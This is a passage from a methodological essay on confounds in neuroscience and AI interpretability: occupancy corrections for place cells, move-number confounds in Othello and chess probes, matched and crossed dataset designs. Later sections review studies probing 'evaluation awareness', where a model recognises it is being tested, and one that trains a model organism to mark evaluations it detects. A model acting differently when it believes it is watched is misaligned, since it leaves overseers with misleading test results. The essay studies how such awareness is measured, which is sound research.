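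On unaltered reasoning passages, however, one of the token-level autoencoders had the highest detection rate. A researcher who tested only on ordinary reasoning would have preferred the features that depend on the cue words. The 66% applies to one kind of reasoning in one layer of one model. A feature that covers a whole passage could also still use other signs, such as the description of a failed attempt. But the result makes it likely that this model's activations carry information about backtracking even when the usual words are absent, and that the token-level features did not capture it.

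## When places or squares are visited or filled unequally

Two conditions can also differ in occupancy, which means how long an animal spends in each place or, on a game board, whether each square holds a piece. Unequal time affects how much data each place contributes and what the animal was doing there. The number of filled squares changes predictably during a game, so a unit that only tracks the move number can seem to represent the board.

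### Dividing spikes by time

Some neurons, called place cells, fire mainly when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Spike counts alone can't identify them. If a rat spends 60 seconds by a wall and 10 seconds in the centre, a cell that fires at 2 spikes per second in both places produces 120 spikes by the wall and 20 in the centre.

Researchers therefore use a firing-rate map, which divides the spikes in each bin of the floor by the time spent there. This works because a bin that the rat occupies for twice as long collects twice as many spikes on average. In the example, both places come out at 2 Hz. Lomi, Jeffery and Mitchell (2023), in *Convergence of location, direction, and theta in the rat anteroventral thalamic nucleus*, made such maps with 2 × 2 cm bins for rats foraging in a 90 × 90 cm box. They smoothed the spike counts and the times separately before dividing.

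But the rate in each bin is still an average over everything the animal did there. Suppose a cell fires at 10 Hz when the animal faces north and at 2 Hz otherwise, wherever it is. The animal faces north for 80% of its time in the west arm of a maze and 30% of its time in the east arm. The map shows

West: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 Hz
East: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 Hz.

The cell's apparent preference for the west arm, a gap of 4 Hz, comes entirely from differences in how much of its time in each arm the animal spent facing each direction. Dividing by time corrected for how long the animal was in each arm, but not for which way it faced.

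*Boundary coding in the rat subiculum*, a study of cells that respond to walls, notes that freely moving animals always sample places and directions unevenly. The imbalance is often worst at the edges, which an animal can approach only from certain directions.

A cell that tracks only place can also look like a head-direction cell, which fires when the animal faces a particular way. Suppose a cell fires at 10 Hz in the west arm and 2 Hz in the east arm, whichever way the animal faces. The animal spends 100 seconds in each arm, facing north for 80 seconds in the west and 30 in the east. The cell then averages 7.8 Hz when the animal faces north and 3.8 Hz otherwise.

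*Environment geometry alters subiculum boundary vector cell receptive fields* tests for this with a "distributive hypothesis" map, which predicts a cell's firing rate for each direction if the cell responded only to place. For each direction, it averages the rates from the place map, weighted by the time the animal spent in each place while facing that way. For the west-arm cell, it predicts exactly 7.8 and 3.8 Hz, leaving no directional response to explain. The control is conservative because a true response to direction also affects the place map. For the north-facing cell, the control predicts 7.3 Hz facing north and 5.3 Hz otherwise, so it attributes 2 Hz of a real 8 Hz difference to place.

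### Fitting position and direction together

A joint model avoids this leak by estimating both responses at once. Burgess, Cacucci and colleagues (2005), in *Characterizing multiple independent behavioral correlates of cell firing in freely moving animals*, introduced the version that researchers of spatial cells often use. It treats the firing rate as the product of a position factor pᵢ and a direction factor dⱼ. If the animal spends tᵢⱼ seconds in position bin i while facing direction j, the expected number of spikes is

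pᵢ × dⱼ × tᵢⱼ.

The fitting procedure looks for the factors that make the recorded spikes most probable. If the spike counts vary randomly around these expected numbers (a Poisson distribution), the best factors satisfy

pᵢ = (spikes in position i) / Σⱼ dⱼ tᵢⱼ
dⱼ = (spikes in direction j) / Σᵢ pᵢ tᵢⱼ.

Each formula uses the other's result, so the procedure alternates between them until the values stop changing. For the north-facing cell, with 100 seconds in each arm, it can start from the uncorrected position rates of 8.4 and 4.4. One round changes them to about 7.2 and 6.5, so the ratio between the arms falls from 1.9 to 1.1. Further rounds bring it to 1. The ratio of the direction factors becomes 5 to 1, which matches the cell's true rates of 10 and 2 Hz.

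Like a comparison within strata, the model can't separate the two responses if the animal always faces north in one arm and never in the other. It also assumes that the responses multiply. Suppose a cell fires at 10 Hz when the animal faces north in the west arm and at 2 Hz otherwise. The best fit then predicts about 9.5 Hz for that combination, 4.0 Hz for other directions in the west arm, 3.4 Hz for north in the east arm and 1.4 Hz for other directions there. A researcher who looked only at the fitted factors would report separate preferences for the west arm and for north. Comparing the predicted and recorded rates for each combination reveals the mistake.

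Lomi and colleagues applied the correction to 733 cells from the anteroventral thalamus, a deep brain structure where no one had previously reported place cells. They used 64 position bins and 60 direction bins to give the two variables similar weight. They measured information in bits per spike, which is higher when a cell's firing depends more on position or direction.

| Average change after correction | Head-direction cells without theta rhythm | Head-direction cells with theta rhythm | Place cells |
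|---|---|---|---|
| Information about location | −68.2% | −23.2% | −7% |
| Information about direction | −2.4% | −2.9% | −34.5% |

Theta is a brain rhythm, here of 6 to 12 cycles per second. Each of the two purer types mostly lost information about the variable it was not supposed to represent. This is expected if uneven sampling produced much of that information, and it supports the claim that the 61 place cells respond to place. But the percentages exaggerate the practical importance for head-direction cells, because these cells had little information about location anyway. They averaged 0.08 bits per spike, compared with 1.37 for place cells, and the study required more than 0.8 for a place cell.

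The correction changed the results for cells with theta rhythm far less uniformly. Their information about location fell by 84% in one case and rose by 47% in another, so uneven sampling can hide a response as well as create one. Twenty of these 158 cells also met the criteria for place cells. Lomi and colleagues show one cell with a field away from the walls, where the rat could arrive from any direction, and another with a clear preferred direction but no place field. These two cells make it harder to attribute every combined response to sampling, though they are only selected examples.

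### Other behaviour in the same place

Firing rates rarely depend only on position and direction. They can also vary with running speed and small differences in the animal's path. Takahashi (2013), in *Hierarchical organization of context in the hippocampal episodic code*, reduced these differences by comparing activity in the central stem of a figure-eight maze, which five rats ran through on every route under three sets of rules. The analysis also estimated and adjusted for the effects of running speed, head direction and sideways position. Of 522 place cells, 268 still fired at different rates depending on the route or the rule.

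The result is good evidence that place alone does not determine these cells' firing. However, a straight-line adjustment for speed would not fully correct for a cell that fires most at medium speed. Each cell could also qualify through more than one comparison at the 5% level, so chance would account for more than 5% of the cells, but probably well under half.

Because the rats followed each rule for a block of laps, slow drift in a cell's firing could also look like a response to the rule. Takahashi repeated the blocks and found similar activity both times, which makes drift less likely. Drift is even less likely to explain the differences between routes under the two alternation rules, because the rats switched sides every lap.

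A researcher can also correct within each place. *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* tests whether cells prefer a direction relative to some point in a maze of 61 platforms. It corrects for the distribution of directions the animal faced on each platform. If the animal nearly always faced the goal on one platform, frequent firing when it faced the goal there would be weak evidence of a preference for that direction. Correcting with a single distribution for the whole maze would miss this.

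### Rarely visited places inflate information scores

Even when nothing else differs between places, short visits can make a cell look selective. The usual measure of spatial information is

I = Σ pᵢ (rᵢ / r) log₂(rᵢ / r),

where pᵢ is the share of time in bin i, rᵢ is the firing rate there and r is the average rate. A cell that fires evenly everywhere scores 0. One that fires only in a quarter of the floor, and evenly within it, scores 2 bits per spike.

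With limited data, a cell with no spatial preference still scores above 0 because its estimated rates vary by chance. Suppose it fires at 1 Hz everywhere and the animal spends 0.2 seconds in one corner. In about one session in six, the cell fires exactly once there and the map shows 5 Hz. In most other sessions, the map shows 0 Hz. Both errors increase the score, because the formula measures any departure from the average rate.

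If a cell has no preference and random spike counts, each bin adds about 0.72/N bits per spike, where N is the total number of spikes, as long as the bin contains a few spikes on average. The time in the bin drops out: a short visit gives a noisier rate but also has less weight. A corner that accounts for 1% of the session therefore inflates the score about as much as a bin that accounts for 10%. With K bins, the total bias is roughly

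0.72 (K − 1) / N.

This bias can create a difference between conditions. On a map with 64 bins, it adds about 0.05 bits per spike for a 1 Hz cell in a 16-minute session and 0.2 in a 4-minute session. A researcher who compared a common condition with a rare one could conclude that the cell is four times as selective for place in the rare condition.

The bias can be large for cells that seldom fire. A cell that fires at random at 0.1 Hz produces about 48 spikes in eight minutes. On an unsmoothed map of 64 equally visited bins, it would score about 1 bit per spike, above the 0.8 threshold that Lomi and colleagues used. As further safeguards, they smoothed the maps, required a peak rate above 1 Hz and excluded cells that fired over a large part of the box. The place cells' maps also had an average correlation of 0.9 between two sessions in the light, which random spikes would not produce.

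Because the bias depends on the number of bins, *Boundary coding in the rat subiculum* compared positional and directional information using about 60 bins for each. To compare two conditions, a researcher should also equalise the recording time in each bin, for example by discarding randomly chosen visits from the longer condition, and should exclude from both conditions any bin that the animal hardly visited in one.

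### Othello discs count the moves

The effect of filled squares is easy to study in board-game networks because a program can calculate the exact board after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal Othello moves. Unlike the chess network in the look-ahead studies, the model never receives the board. They trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white.

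Othello starts with four discs in the centre. Each move adds one disc and may change the colour of others, but no disc leaves the board, so the board holds 4 + n discs after n moves. Of the 64 squares, 14 are filled after 10 moves and 54 after 50. Any unit whose activation follows the move number will correlate with filled squares.

Suppose a unit outputs only the move number. A researcher samples positions evenly from moves 1 to 60 and tests whether the unit detects a disc on one square outside the centre. If the 60 initially empty squares fill in random order, the chance that this square is filled after n moves is n/60. The unit then averages 40.3 when the square is filled and 20.3 when it is empty, which gives a Cohen's d of about 1.41 and an AUC of about 0.83. It would score the same for each of the other 59 squares. In real games, squares near the centre tend to fill earlier, so the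 scores would vary. But among positions with the same move number, the unit's output is identical whether the square is filled or empty.

The disc count also helps in interpreting probe accuracy. Li, Hopkins and colleagues report that a probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 52.95% of the time, which agrees with the disc count averaged over a game. (A footnote in the paper gives this error as 47%, but that is the accuracy.) A probe that identified every filled square but guessed the colours at random would be wrong on about half of the filled squares, or 26.5% of all squares. Linear probes on a network with random weights had errors of 26.7% to 28.9%. That is far better than always predicting "empty", but no better than identifying the filled squares and guessing their colours. Which squares are filled is a simple function of the list of moves.

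So random weights are a more informative baseline than a constant guess. In the trained network, probes with an extra layer had an error of only 1.7%. They must therefore have read the colours too.

### Chess features that track the opening

In chess, captures reduce the number of pieces over the game, and most pieces are still on their starting squares after the first few moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used chess and Othello to evaluate sparse autoencoders. For each game, the researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders on activations from models that had learned from move lists.

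One of Karvonen and colleagues' measures is how well the features reconstruct the board. A feature counts as a detector of a property, such as "there is a knight on f3", if the property holds in at least 95% of the positions where the feature's activation exceeds a threshold. This percentage is the feature's precision. They assigned properties to features using 1,000 games, then used the features to predict the boards in another 1,000. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of true cases found).

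A feature that tracks only the move number can still have high precision as a detector of a piece on a square. Suppose White's queenside rook is still on a1 in 98% of opening positions, 60% of middlegame positions and 15% of endgame positions. A feature that is active in every opening position and nowhere else has a precision of 98%, so it looks like a detector of a rook on a1. It would also look like a detector of any other piece that rarely leaves its starting square early, such as the other rook.

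Karvonen and colleagues recognised this problem and did not score pieces on their starting squares. When they included these pieces, F1 rose from 0.01 to 0.52 for an autoencoder trained on the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. Including the starting squares would therefore have raised the scores of features that track how far the game has progressed.

Excluding these squares does not control for confounds in more abstract properties, such as whether the player to move still has a queen. The available control for these properties is a network with random weights. The table gives the best reconstruction scores for autoencoders trained on each network.

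| Property of the player to move | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Has a queen | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Has both bishops | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Can still castle | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.92 | 0.00 |

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the high scores for random weights to correlations with the move number or with patterns in the text, such as the notation for castling. The score of 0.97 for the queen is therefore very weak evidence that training produced a queen feature, but these correlations can't explain the score for check. For pieces away from their starting squares, random weights scored only 0.01, compared with 0.85 for the trained network, so the main chess result also holds.

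A comparison with random weights can still understate the confound, because training may produce units that mark particular stages of the text more sharply than an untrained network does, like the positional neurons in other language models. Comparing each feature's precision with the base rate at the same move number would test for this directly, but Karvonen and colleagues did not do this.

To make that comparison, let a(n) be the share of the feature's active positions that occur at move n, and b(n) the share of all positions at move n that have the property. A feature that tracks only the move number has an expected precision of

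B = Σ a(n) b(n).

The next table applies this to the rook on a1, with equal numbers of opening, middlegame and endgame positions. For simplicity, it treats each phase as a single move number.

| Feature | Precision | Base rate over all positions | Base rate at the same stage, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active throughout the opening only | 98% | 58% | 98% |
| Active whenever the rook is on a1 | 100% | 58% | 78% |

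The two features look almost equally good compared with the overall base rate, but compared with B, the rook feature adds 22 percentage points and the opening feature adds nothing. Most of the rook feature's advantage comes from the middlegame and endgame. In the opening, even a perfect detector can beat the base rate by only 2 points, so the researcher also needs games in which the rook leaves a1 early.

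A feature that predicts a piece's position better than the move number does may still be responding to the text of the game. When White castles queenside, the rook moves from a1 to d1, so a feature that responds to the notation for this move would predict a rook on d1 better than the move number does.

### Othello tests at a fixed move number

More recent work on Othello-GPT controls for the move number when designing its datasets. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, call the move number the strongest nuisance variable in their data. They tested whether the network's activations distinguish legal from illegal moves, and took three precautions that apply to many other claims about sequences.

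They first trained their probes on pairs of inputs with the same history. Each pair consisted of a game up to some move and the same game with that move replaced by an illegal one. The two inputs differ only in their last token, so the probe can't use the move number to tell them apart. On new games, the probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUC of 0.94.

In another test, Cao and colleagues measured the distance between activations at consecutive moves. They subtracted the average distance at the same move number in legal games and divided by the standard deviation of those distances. They also evaluated 20 games at each of 25 move numbers, because 1,665 of their 2,415 eligible games had the replaced move at move 20. The resulting score detected illegal moves with an AUC of 0.68.

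Finally, they measured chance performance instead of assuming it. When they compared one legal move with another from the same position, the probe's AUC was 0.49, close to the expected 0.5.

Every legal move in Othello lands on an empty square, so a unit that registers whether the chosen square was already filled would separate legal moves from some illegal ones and could therefore appear to track legality. To check for this, Cao and colleagues distinguished moves to filled squares from moves to empty squares that break another rule. If occupancy explained the results, moves to filled squares should be the easiest to detect, but they were the hardest for a probe trained to classify violations by type. The distance score also detected them less well (AUC 0.60) than moves to empty squares that capture nothing (AUC 0.76).

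The matching does not control for the square being played. Early in a game, the filled squares cluster around the centre and the legal moves lie at the edge of that cluster, so a probe could partly predict legality from the square's location alone. Comparing legal and illegal moves to the same square at the same move number would remove this advantage. The scored games also cover only moves 10 to 34, which leaves out the crowded boards near the end.

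Cao and colleagues kept the 95% precision rule when they compared autoencoders, but they excluded empty squares from the scoring. A corner is almost always empty in the first few moves, so any feature active only then would otherwise count as a detector of an empty corner. This problem is less likely with disc colours. At a given move number, a disc on a given square is unlikely to belong to the player to move in anything like 95% of randomly played games, so a feature that tracks only the move number will seldom reach the threshold.

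The rule also requires only 10 active positions, so a feature can pass by chance. If a feature is active in exactly 10 unrelated positions, and a property holds in half of all positions at those move numbers, the feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing for that property. Testing 128 such properties would produce about one false label for every eight such features. Researchers should report the number of active positions and the base rate next to each feature's precision.

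## Building matched and crossed datasets

A researcher who can still choose or make the inputs can remove an imbalance before recording anything. The first step is to list every property that might differ between the conditions and might affect a unit, including at least target location, sequence position, length, local structure, occupancy and the source of each input. The second is to tabulate each property by condition, comparing whole distributions as well as averages. Combinations of properties need tabulating too, because two sets of texts can match in length and in topic even though the long texts are about mathematics in one set and cooking in the other.

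Tables cover only the properties someone thought to include. For text, a simple classifier given only the words in each prompt can help find others. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tried this on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which are labelled as testing or deployment. The classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone. A researcher who had tabulated only length would have thought the groups fairly well matched. A high score isn't always a problem, because some conditions, such as "this text is French", necessarily affect which words appear. But here "write" and "message" predicted deployment, and neither word has much to do with whether anyone is testing the model.

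The third step is to choose a design. Minimal pairs suit inputs the researcher can edit, crossed designs suit inputs the researcher can generate, and subsampling works with existing inputs.

### Minimal pairs

The two inputs in a minimal pair differ only in the condition. Mini and colleagues, for example, made such pairs by moving only the cheese in a maze. The advantage is that everything left unchanged is matched, including properties that nobody listed.

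Pairing also reduces the amount of data needed. If the two activations in a pair have correlation r and each has variance s², their difference has variance 2s²(1 − r), compared with 2s² for two unrelated inputs. When r is 0.9, 100 pairs give as precise an estimate of the average difference as 1,000 unpaired inputs per condition.

If every matched pair contains the same edit, a unit that responds to the edit's wording will look selective for the condition. Noël measured how much the wording matters by placing six evaluation framings and six deployment framings around identical task text. For each of the 36 combinations, the average difference in activations between the two framings gave a direction. Across ten models, two directions from the same combination but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, while two directions from different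 combinations had a cosine of 0.37.

The direction therefore depends heavily on the phrase and very little on how many tasks are used. The choice of phrase determined whether larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more or less aware of being tested than smaller ones. The correlation with model size was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. A researcher who uses minimal pairs should express the condition in many ways and keep some of the wordings for the final test. It is also worth having a program check that the parts meant to be identical really are, as Noël did after corrupted line endings changed a result.

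If a researcher can't hold a nuisance variable constant, the next best option is to assign it at random. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems that each came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a conspicuous feature, such as extra punctuation, to one of the two at random. Both solutions are for the same problem, and the feature is on average equally common among correct and incorrect ones. With 400 problems, chance still typically makes the share of solutions with the feature differ by about 5 percentage points between correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the feature to exactly half of the correct solutions would remove that difference.

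This balance helps only comparisons that use the labels. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for finding truthfulness without labels, and these methods did worse when the added feature was conspicuous, even though it was unrelated to correctness.

### Crossed designs and subsampling

A crossed design contains every combination of the condition and the nuisance variable. In the maze example, the dataset has near and far goals in both the upper and the lower half. In each half, the researcher subtracts the unit's average response to far goals from its average response to near goals, then averages the two differences to get the effect of the condition. If the two differences are unequal, the unit's response to the condition depends on the goal's location. The four average responses also show how strongly the unit responds to location.

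A crossed design is the best choice when two properties almost always occur together, because selecting from existing inputs can't reliably separate them. However, it requires inputs for every combination of values. Five nuisance variables and the condition, with two values each, give 64 combinations, and the researcher may have to construct many of the inputs artificially.

Subsampling takes less work. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 mazes per condition, with the goal in the upper half in 80% of the A mazes and 30% of the B mazes. For each goal location, upper or lower half, the researcher keeps every maze from the condition that has fewer and a random sample of the same size from the other condition.

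| Goal | A, recorded | B, recorded | Kept from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 800 | 300 | 300 |
| Lower half | 200 | 700 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

The unit that outputs 1.0 for the upper half and 0.2 for the lower half now averages 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 in both conditions, so the false gap of 0.40 disappears. A unit that also responds 0.1 more strongly in A averages 0.78 in A and 0.68 in the other condition, which gives the correct difference of 0.1.

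Matching discards half of the data, which makes standard errors about 40% larger. In general, the share that remains is the sum over strata of the smaller of p₁(z) and p₀(z). If a second variable has the same imbalance and is unrelated to the first within each condition, 450 of the 1,000 mazes remain. A third such variable leaves 320. Repeating the random selection shows whether the result depends on which mazes were kept.

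Each stratum must contain inputs from both conditions, a requirement called overlap. The researcher has to discard any stratum with inputs from only one condition, and can then make claims only about the strata that remain. Reweighting keeps more of the data but needs the same overlap.

For a continuous variable such as length, the researcher can divide the range into bins and treat each bin as a stratum. This is called histogram matching. The bins, like any strata, have to be narrow.

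### Benchmark questions and chat prompts

One study used a crossed design to examine evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently during tests, the results are misleading. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat prompts. But benchmark questions also differ from chat in format, for instance by listing four possible answers.

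Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the prompts' context (evaluation or deployment) with their format (benchmark or free form). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format were questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. The deployment prompts in free form came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. The deployment prompts in benchmark format were ShareGPT prompts that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as benchmark items. The evaluation prompts in free form were the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

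The original chat prompts had a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248 for the benchmark questions. So Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length, with roughly the same number of questions in each, and drew an equal number of chat prompts from each bin. This left 1,076 prompts in each set, or about 36 per bin.

The first probe was trained only on benchmark questions and chat prompts, as in earlier studies, and the second on all four combinations. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation from last-token activations in layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

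| Prompts | Intended label | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat prompts | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat prompts rewritten as benchmark items | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe followed the format almost completely. It can't have learned this from length, because its training data were matched for length. A formal tone doesn't explain the result either, because the probe classified almost none of the chat prompts as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in academic language but kept them in free form. This also makes it unlikely that the probe was responding to general traces of DeepSeek's writing.

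An error in the rewriting at first made the confound look weaker than it was. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes included the answer when it rewrote a question, and the probe then classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94% or 95%. The benchmark questions contained no answers, so the added answers made the rewrites look less like benchmark items. The probe also reads the last token, so it is especially sensitive to text added at the end.

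### Whether the second probe recognises the source

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference between evaluation and deployment. The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% is weak evidence for this, because the second probe's training data included rewritten chat prompts labelled as deployment. Since every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompt did, a probe could do very well by recognising the typical subjects of ShareGPT prompts, in either format. The test prompts were a random fifth of the same collections, so testing on them can't reveal this problem.

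The probe's perfect score on dialogue openings is suspicious. Devbunova kept only the first turn of each dialogue, which removes the part that makes the item a test. A reader would see little in an ordinary opening line to suggest that it came from an evaluation, so the probe more likely relied on the line's style or source.

Other imbalances remained. Among the prompts in benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten only the deployment prompts. The length matching covered only the first probe's two sets. The dialogue openings were shorter than the chat prompts, and the benchmark questions were slightly shorter than the rewrites, so the evaluation prompts tended to be shorter within each format. The second probe could have used this length difference.

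Leaving out whole sources would be a better test. A researcher could add a second collection of chat prompts, train the probe on ShareGPT and two of the benchmarks, and test it on the new chat collection and the third benchmark, with each test prompt in both formats. If the probe still separated evaluation from deployment, it could not simply be recognising the collections from its training. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the new collections might differ from the old ones in other ways.

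A similar method can find individual features that depend on the source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes classifiers that detect malicious prompts from SAE features. A classifier is trained on all the datasets, then retrained with each one left out in turn. A feature whose weight stays about the same probably reflects attacks in general, while one whose weight collapses or changes sign depends on particular datasets. An example is a feature that detects email layout, if only one dataset contains emails. A change in weight can be misleading, though, because a classifier can shift weight between two similar features without changing what it detects.

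### Other evidence from paired and rewritten prompts

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave Devbunova's prompts to open language models and scored how well the models themselves distinguished evaluation from deployment. The best AUC in 32 runs was 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B had scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but fell to 0.508, close to chance, on these prompts, apparently because it had been relying on the format.

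However, Nayan and colleagues also report that probes trained on the Situational Awareness Dataset kept an AUC of at least 0.98 on reworded prompts from the same dataset, and they conclude that the models represent evaluation independently of format. Noël could separate the dataset's prompts almost perfectly by their words. Its testing prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions about the model's situation, and its deployment prompts are real requests from users. A paraphrase usually keeps the subject, so the probe could score well by distinguishing questions about AI models from requests for help with a message.

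Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided this problem in training. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differ in what they state, such as whether the model is talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated evaluation from deployment with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models tested. Since the pairs contain no benchmark questions, training on them can't have fitted the direction to the format of those questions.

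The test prompts still differed in source. The deployment prompts came from WildChat, another collection of real conversations, and the evaluation prompts came from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The direction could separate the two sets by any difference between them that lies along it. Heidari and colleagues compared it with random directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the separation. Choosing the best of many layers also tends to raise the AUC, which in some models fell below 0.5 at other layers.

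Comparing prompts within each source gives a less favourable result. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a language model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognises an evaluation. They then tested whether directions from contrasting prompts could predict the sign before the model wrote it. Four such directions had median AUCs of only 0.45 to 0.56 across four datasets. One of them came from the same earlier research as the 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used. On WildChat, where the prompts with and without the sign came from the same source, its AUC was 0.48.

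The same direction reached 0.93 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But its prompts all begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97. Prompts matched by source can therefore still differ in format.

The near-chance results don't rule out a real signal, because Donnelly and colleagues computed the directions on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, whose activations may differ. Another direction, based on whether the original model's written reasoning mentioned a test, had an AUC of 0.79 on WildChat but only about 0.5 on two other datasets. The evidence for a general representation of being tested is still weak, because the high scores come mostly from comparisons between sources and few stay high within a source.

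### Variables that should not be matched

A researcher should not match on a consequence of the condition, as in the example of birth control pills and pregnancy. Suppose that telling a model about a test makes it plan longer answers, and that a unit responds to the planned length. Keeping only answers of equal length would remove most of the unit's response. The researcher can instead separate the effect of the test from that of planned length by asking for short and long answers in both conditions.

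A model may recognise a test because the prompt looks like one. It might then mistake a chat request with four answer options for a test, and Devbunova's first probe would be right about the model's state but wrong about where the prompt came from. Matching the format is still necessary to show that the unit tracks evaluation beyond its usual appearance, but it would be a mistake if the claim is only that the unit responds to anything that looks like a test.

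Matching on an outcome, such as whether the model answered correctly, can create an association that the original data did not contain. Suppose the prompts in condition A contain a hint and those in condition B do not. Half the questions in each condition are easy, and a unit outputs 1 for easy questions and 0 for hard ones. Before matching, the unit averages 0.5 in both conditions, so it is not selective for hints.

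The model answers 90% of the easy questions correctly with or without a hint. It answers 60% of the hard ones correctly with a hint and 20% without. Out of 1,000 questions per condition, it therefore gets 750 right in A and 550 right in B. A researcher who matches on correctness keeps 550 right and 250 wrong answers from each. The unit's averages are then

A: (550 × 0.60 + 250 × 0.20) / 800 = 0.475
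B: (550 × 0.82 + 250 × 0.11) / 800 = 0.60.

The unit now seems to respond more strongly without a hint. A correct answer is more likely to belong to an easy question when there is no hint, so fixing the outcome gives the two conditions different mixes of easy and hard questions. Keeping only the correct answers makes the bias worse, with averages of 0.60 with a hint and 0.82 without. Statisticians call this collider bias. Chess studies that keep only the puzzles a network solves face the same risk when they compare types of puzzle.

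Researchers often match on correctness to control for difficulty. A separate measure of difficulty is safer, such as the error rates of people who answered the same questions. Properties that are fixed before the condition takes effect, such as the maze layout or the question's subject, are usually safe to match. Li and colleagues had a special reason to match the share of correct predictions, because their score was a drop in accuracy.

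### Missing combinations and unnatural rewrites

Some combinations of variables can't exist. For example, a legal Othello move never lands on a filled square, and the route to a goal can't be shorter than the straight line. When a combination is impossible, the researcher has to leave the affected strata out of both conditions and narrow the claim to the remaining strata.

Other combinations are possible but awkward, such as turning a request for a birthday poem into a question with four answers. Devbunova therefore had a language model sort the chat prompts by the kind of reasoning they needed, and rewrote only those that fitted a benchmark. This avoids the oddest rewrites, but the rewritten prompts then cover different subjects from the chat prompts as a whole. Comparing each rewrite with its original would remove that difference.

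Even a mild paraphrase can make a model less accurate at telling testing from deployment. When Nayan and colleagues replaced each prompt with the best of three neutral paraphrases, as chosen by a language model, accuracy fell significantly in 13 of 36 models. A unit that separates rewritten prompts from natural ones may therefore be responding to the rewriting. The simplest control is to rewrite every prompt with the same model. It would rewrite each benchmark question once in its original format and once as a free-form question, and each chat prompt once in its original format and once as a benchmark question. All four combinations of source and format would then contain the rewriter's style.

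### Matching in recordings over time

Researchers can't rewrite an animal's behaviour, so they mostly have to subsample brain recordings. In *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of eight mice in a T-shaped maze. They wanted to know whether the neurons encode location differently when a mouse is working for a reward than when it is exploring freely.

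They trained classifiers to read which of three parts of the maze the mouse was in. If the encoding is the same in both contexts, a classifier trained in one should work equally well in the other. Their measure was

½ [accuracy(task → task) + accuracy(free → free) − accuracy(task → free) − accuracy(free → task)],

where the arrow leads from the training data to the test data. But the mice divided their time differently between the three parts in the two contexts. A classifier could therefore do worse in the other context merely because the mouse was more often in a part that is hard to recognise. Chen and colleagues subsampled the time points so that each dataset contained the same number from each part, and averaged the results over 400 random selections. They also analysed movement towards the arms and movement back separately. Without this separation, the evidence for a difference looked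 stronger in all 12 sessions, which suggests that direction was a confound.

Matched time points are still not independent. The recordings had 25 time points per second, and each prediction used about 0.4 seconds of spikes, so neighbouring predictions shared much of their data. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by assuming the variance was 12 times as large as for independent points. With that factor, the difference between contexts was significant in 11 of 12 sessions. When they estimated the factor from the data, it was between 39 and 58, and the difference remained significant in only one session.

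They argue that the estimates are too high, because their method counts time points as independent only once the correlation between prediction errors has dropped to zero. This is plausible, since if the correlation fell by 10% with each time point, it would take about 45 steps to reach 1%, but the right factor would be (1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 19. Going by the p-values in the paper, eight of the 12 sessions would still be significant with that factor. So the evidence for a difference is reasonably good, though weaker than 11 of 12 suggests.

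The order of the session is a bigger problem. The mice always did the task first, then waited five minutes and explored freely. Any slow drift in the neurons' firing would also make a classifier trained on one context work less well in the other. Subsampling can't correct for this because the two contexts never occur at the same stage of a session. Alternating several short blocks of task and free exploration would spread both contexts across the session.

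## Control comparisons on activations already recorded

A researcher who can't collect new data can still correct for an imbalance during the analysis. This requires a record of the nuisance variable, as well as overlap between the conditions. The most direct correction is the stratified difference, which is the within-stratum effect with weights that the researcher chooses:

D = Σ q(z) [m₁(z) − m₀(z)],

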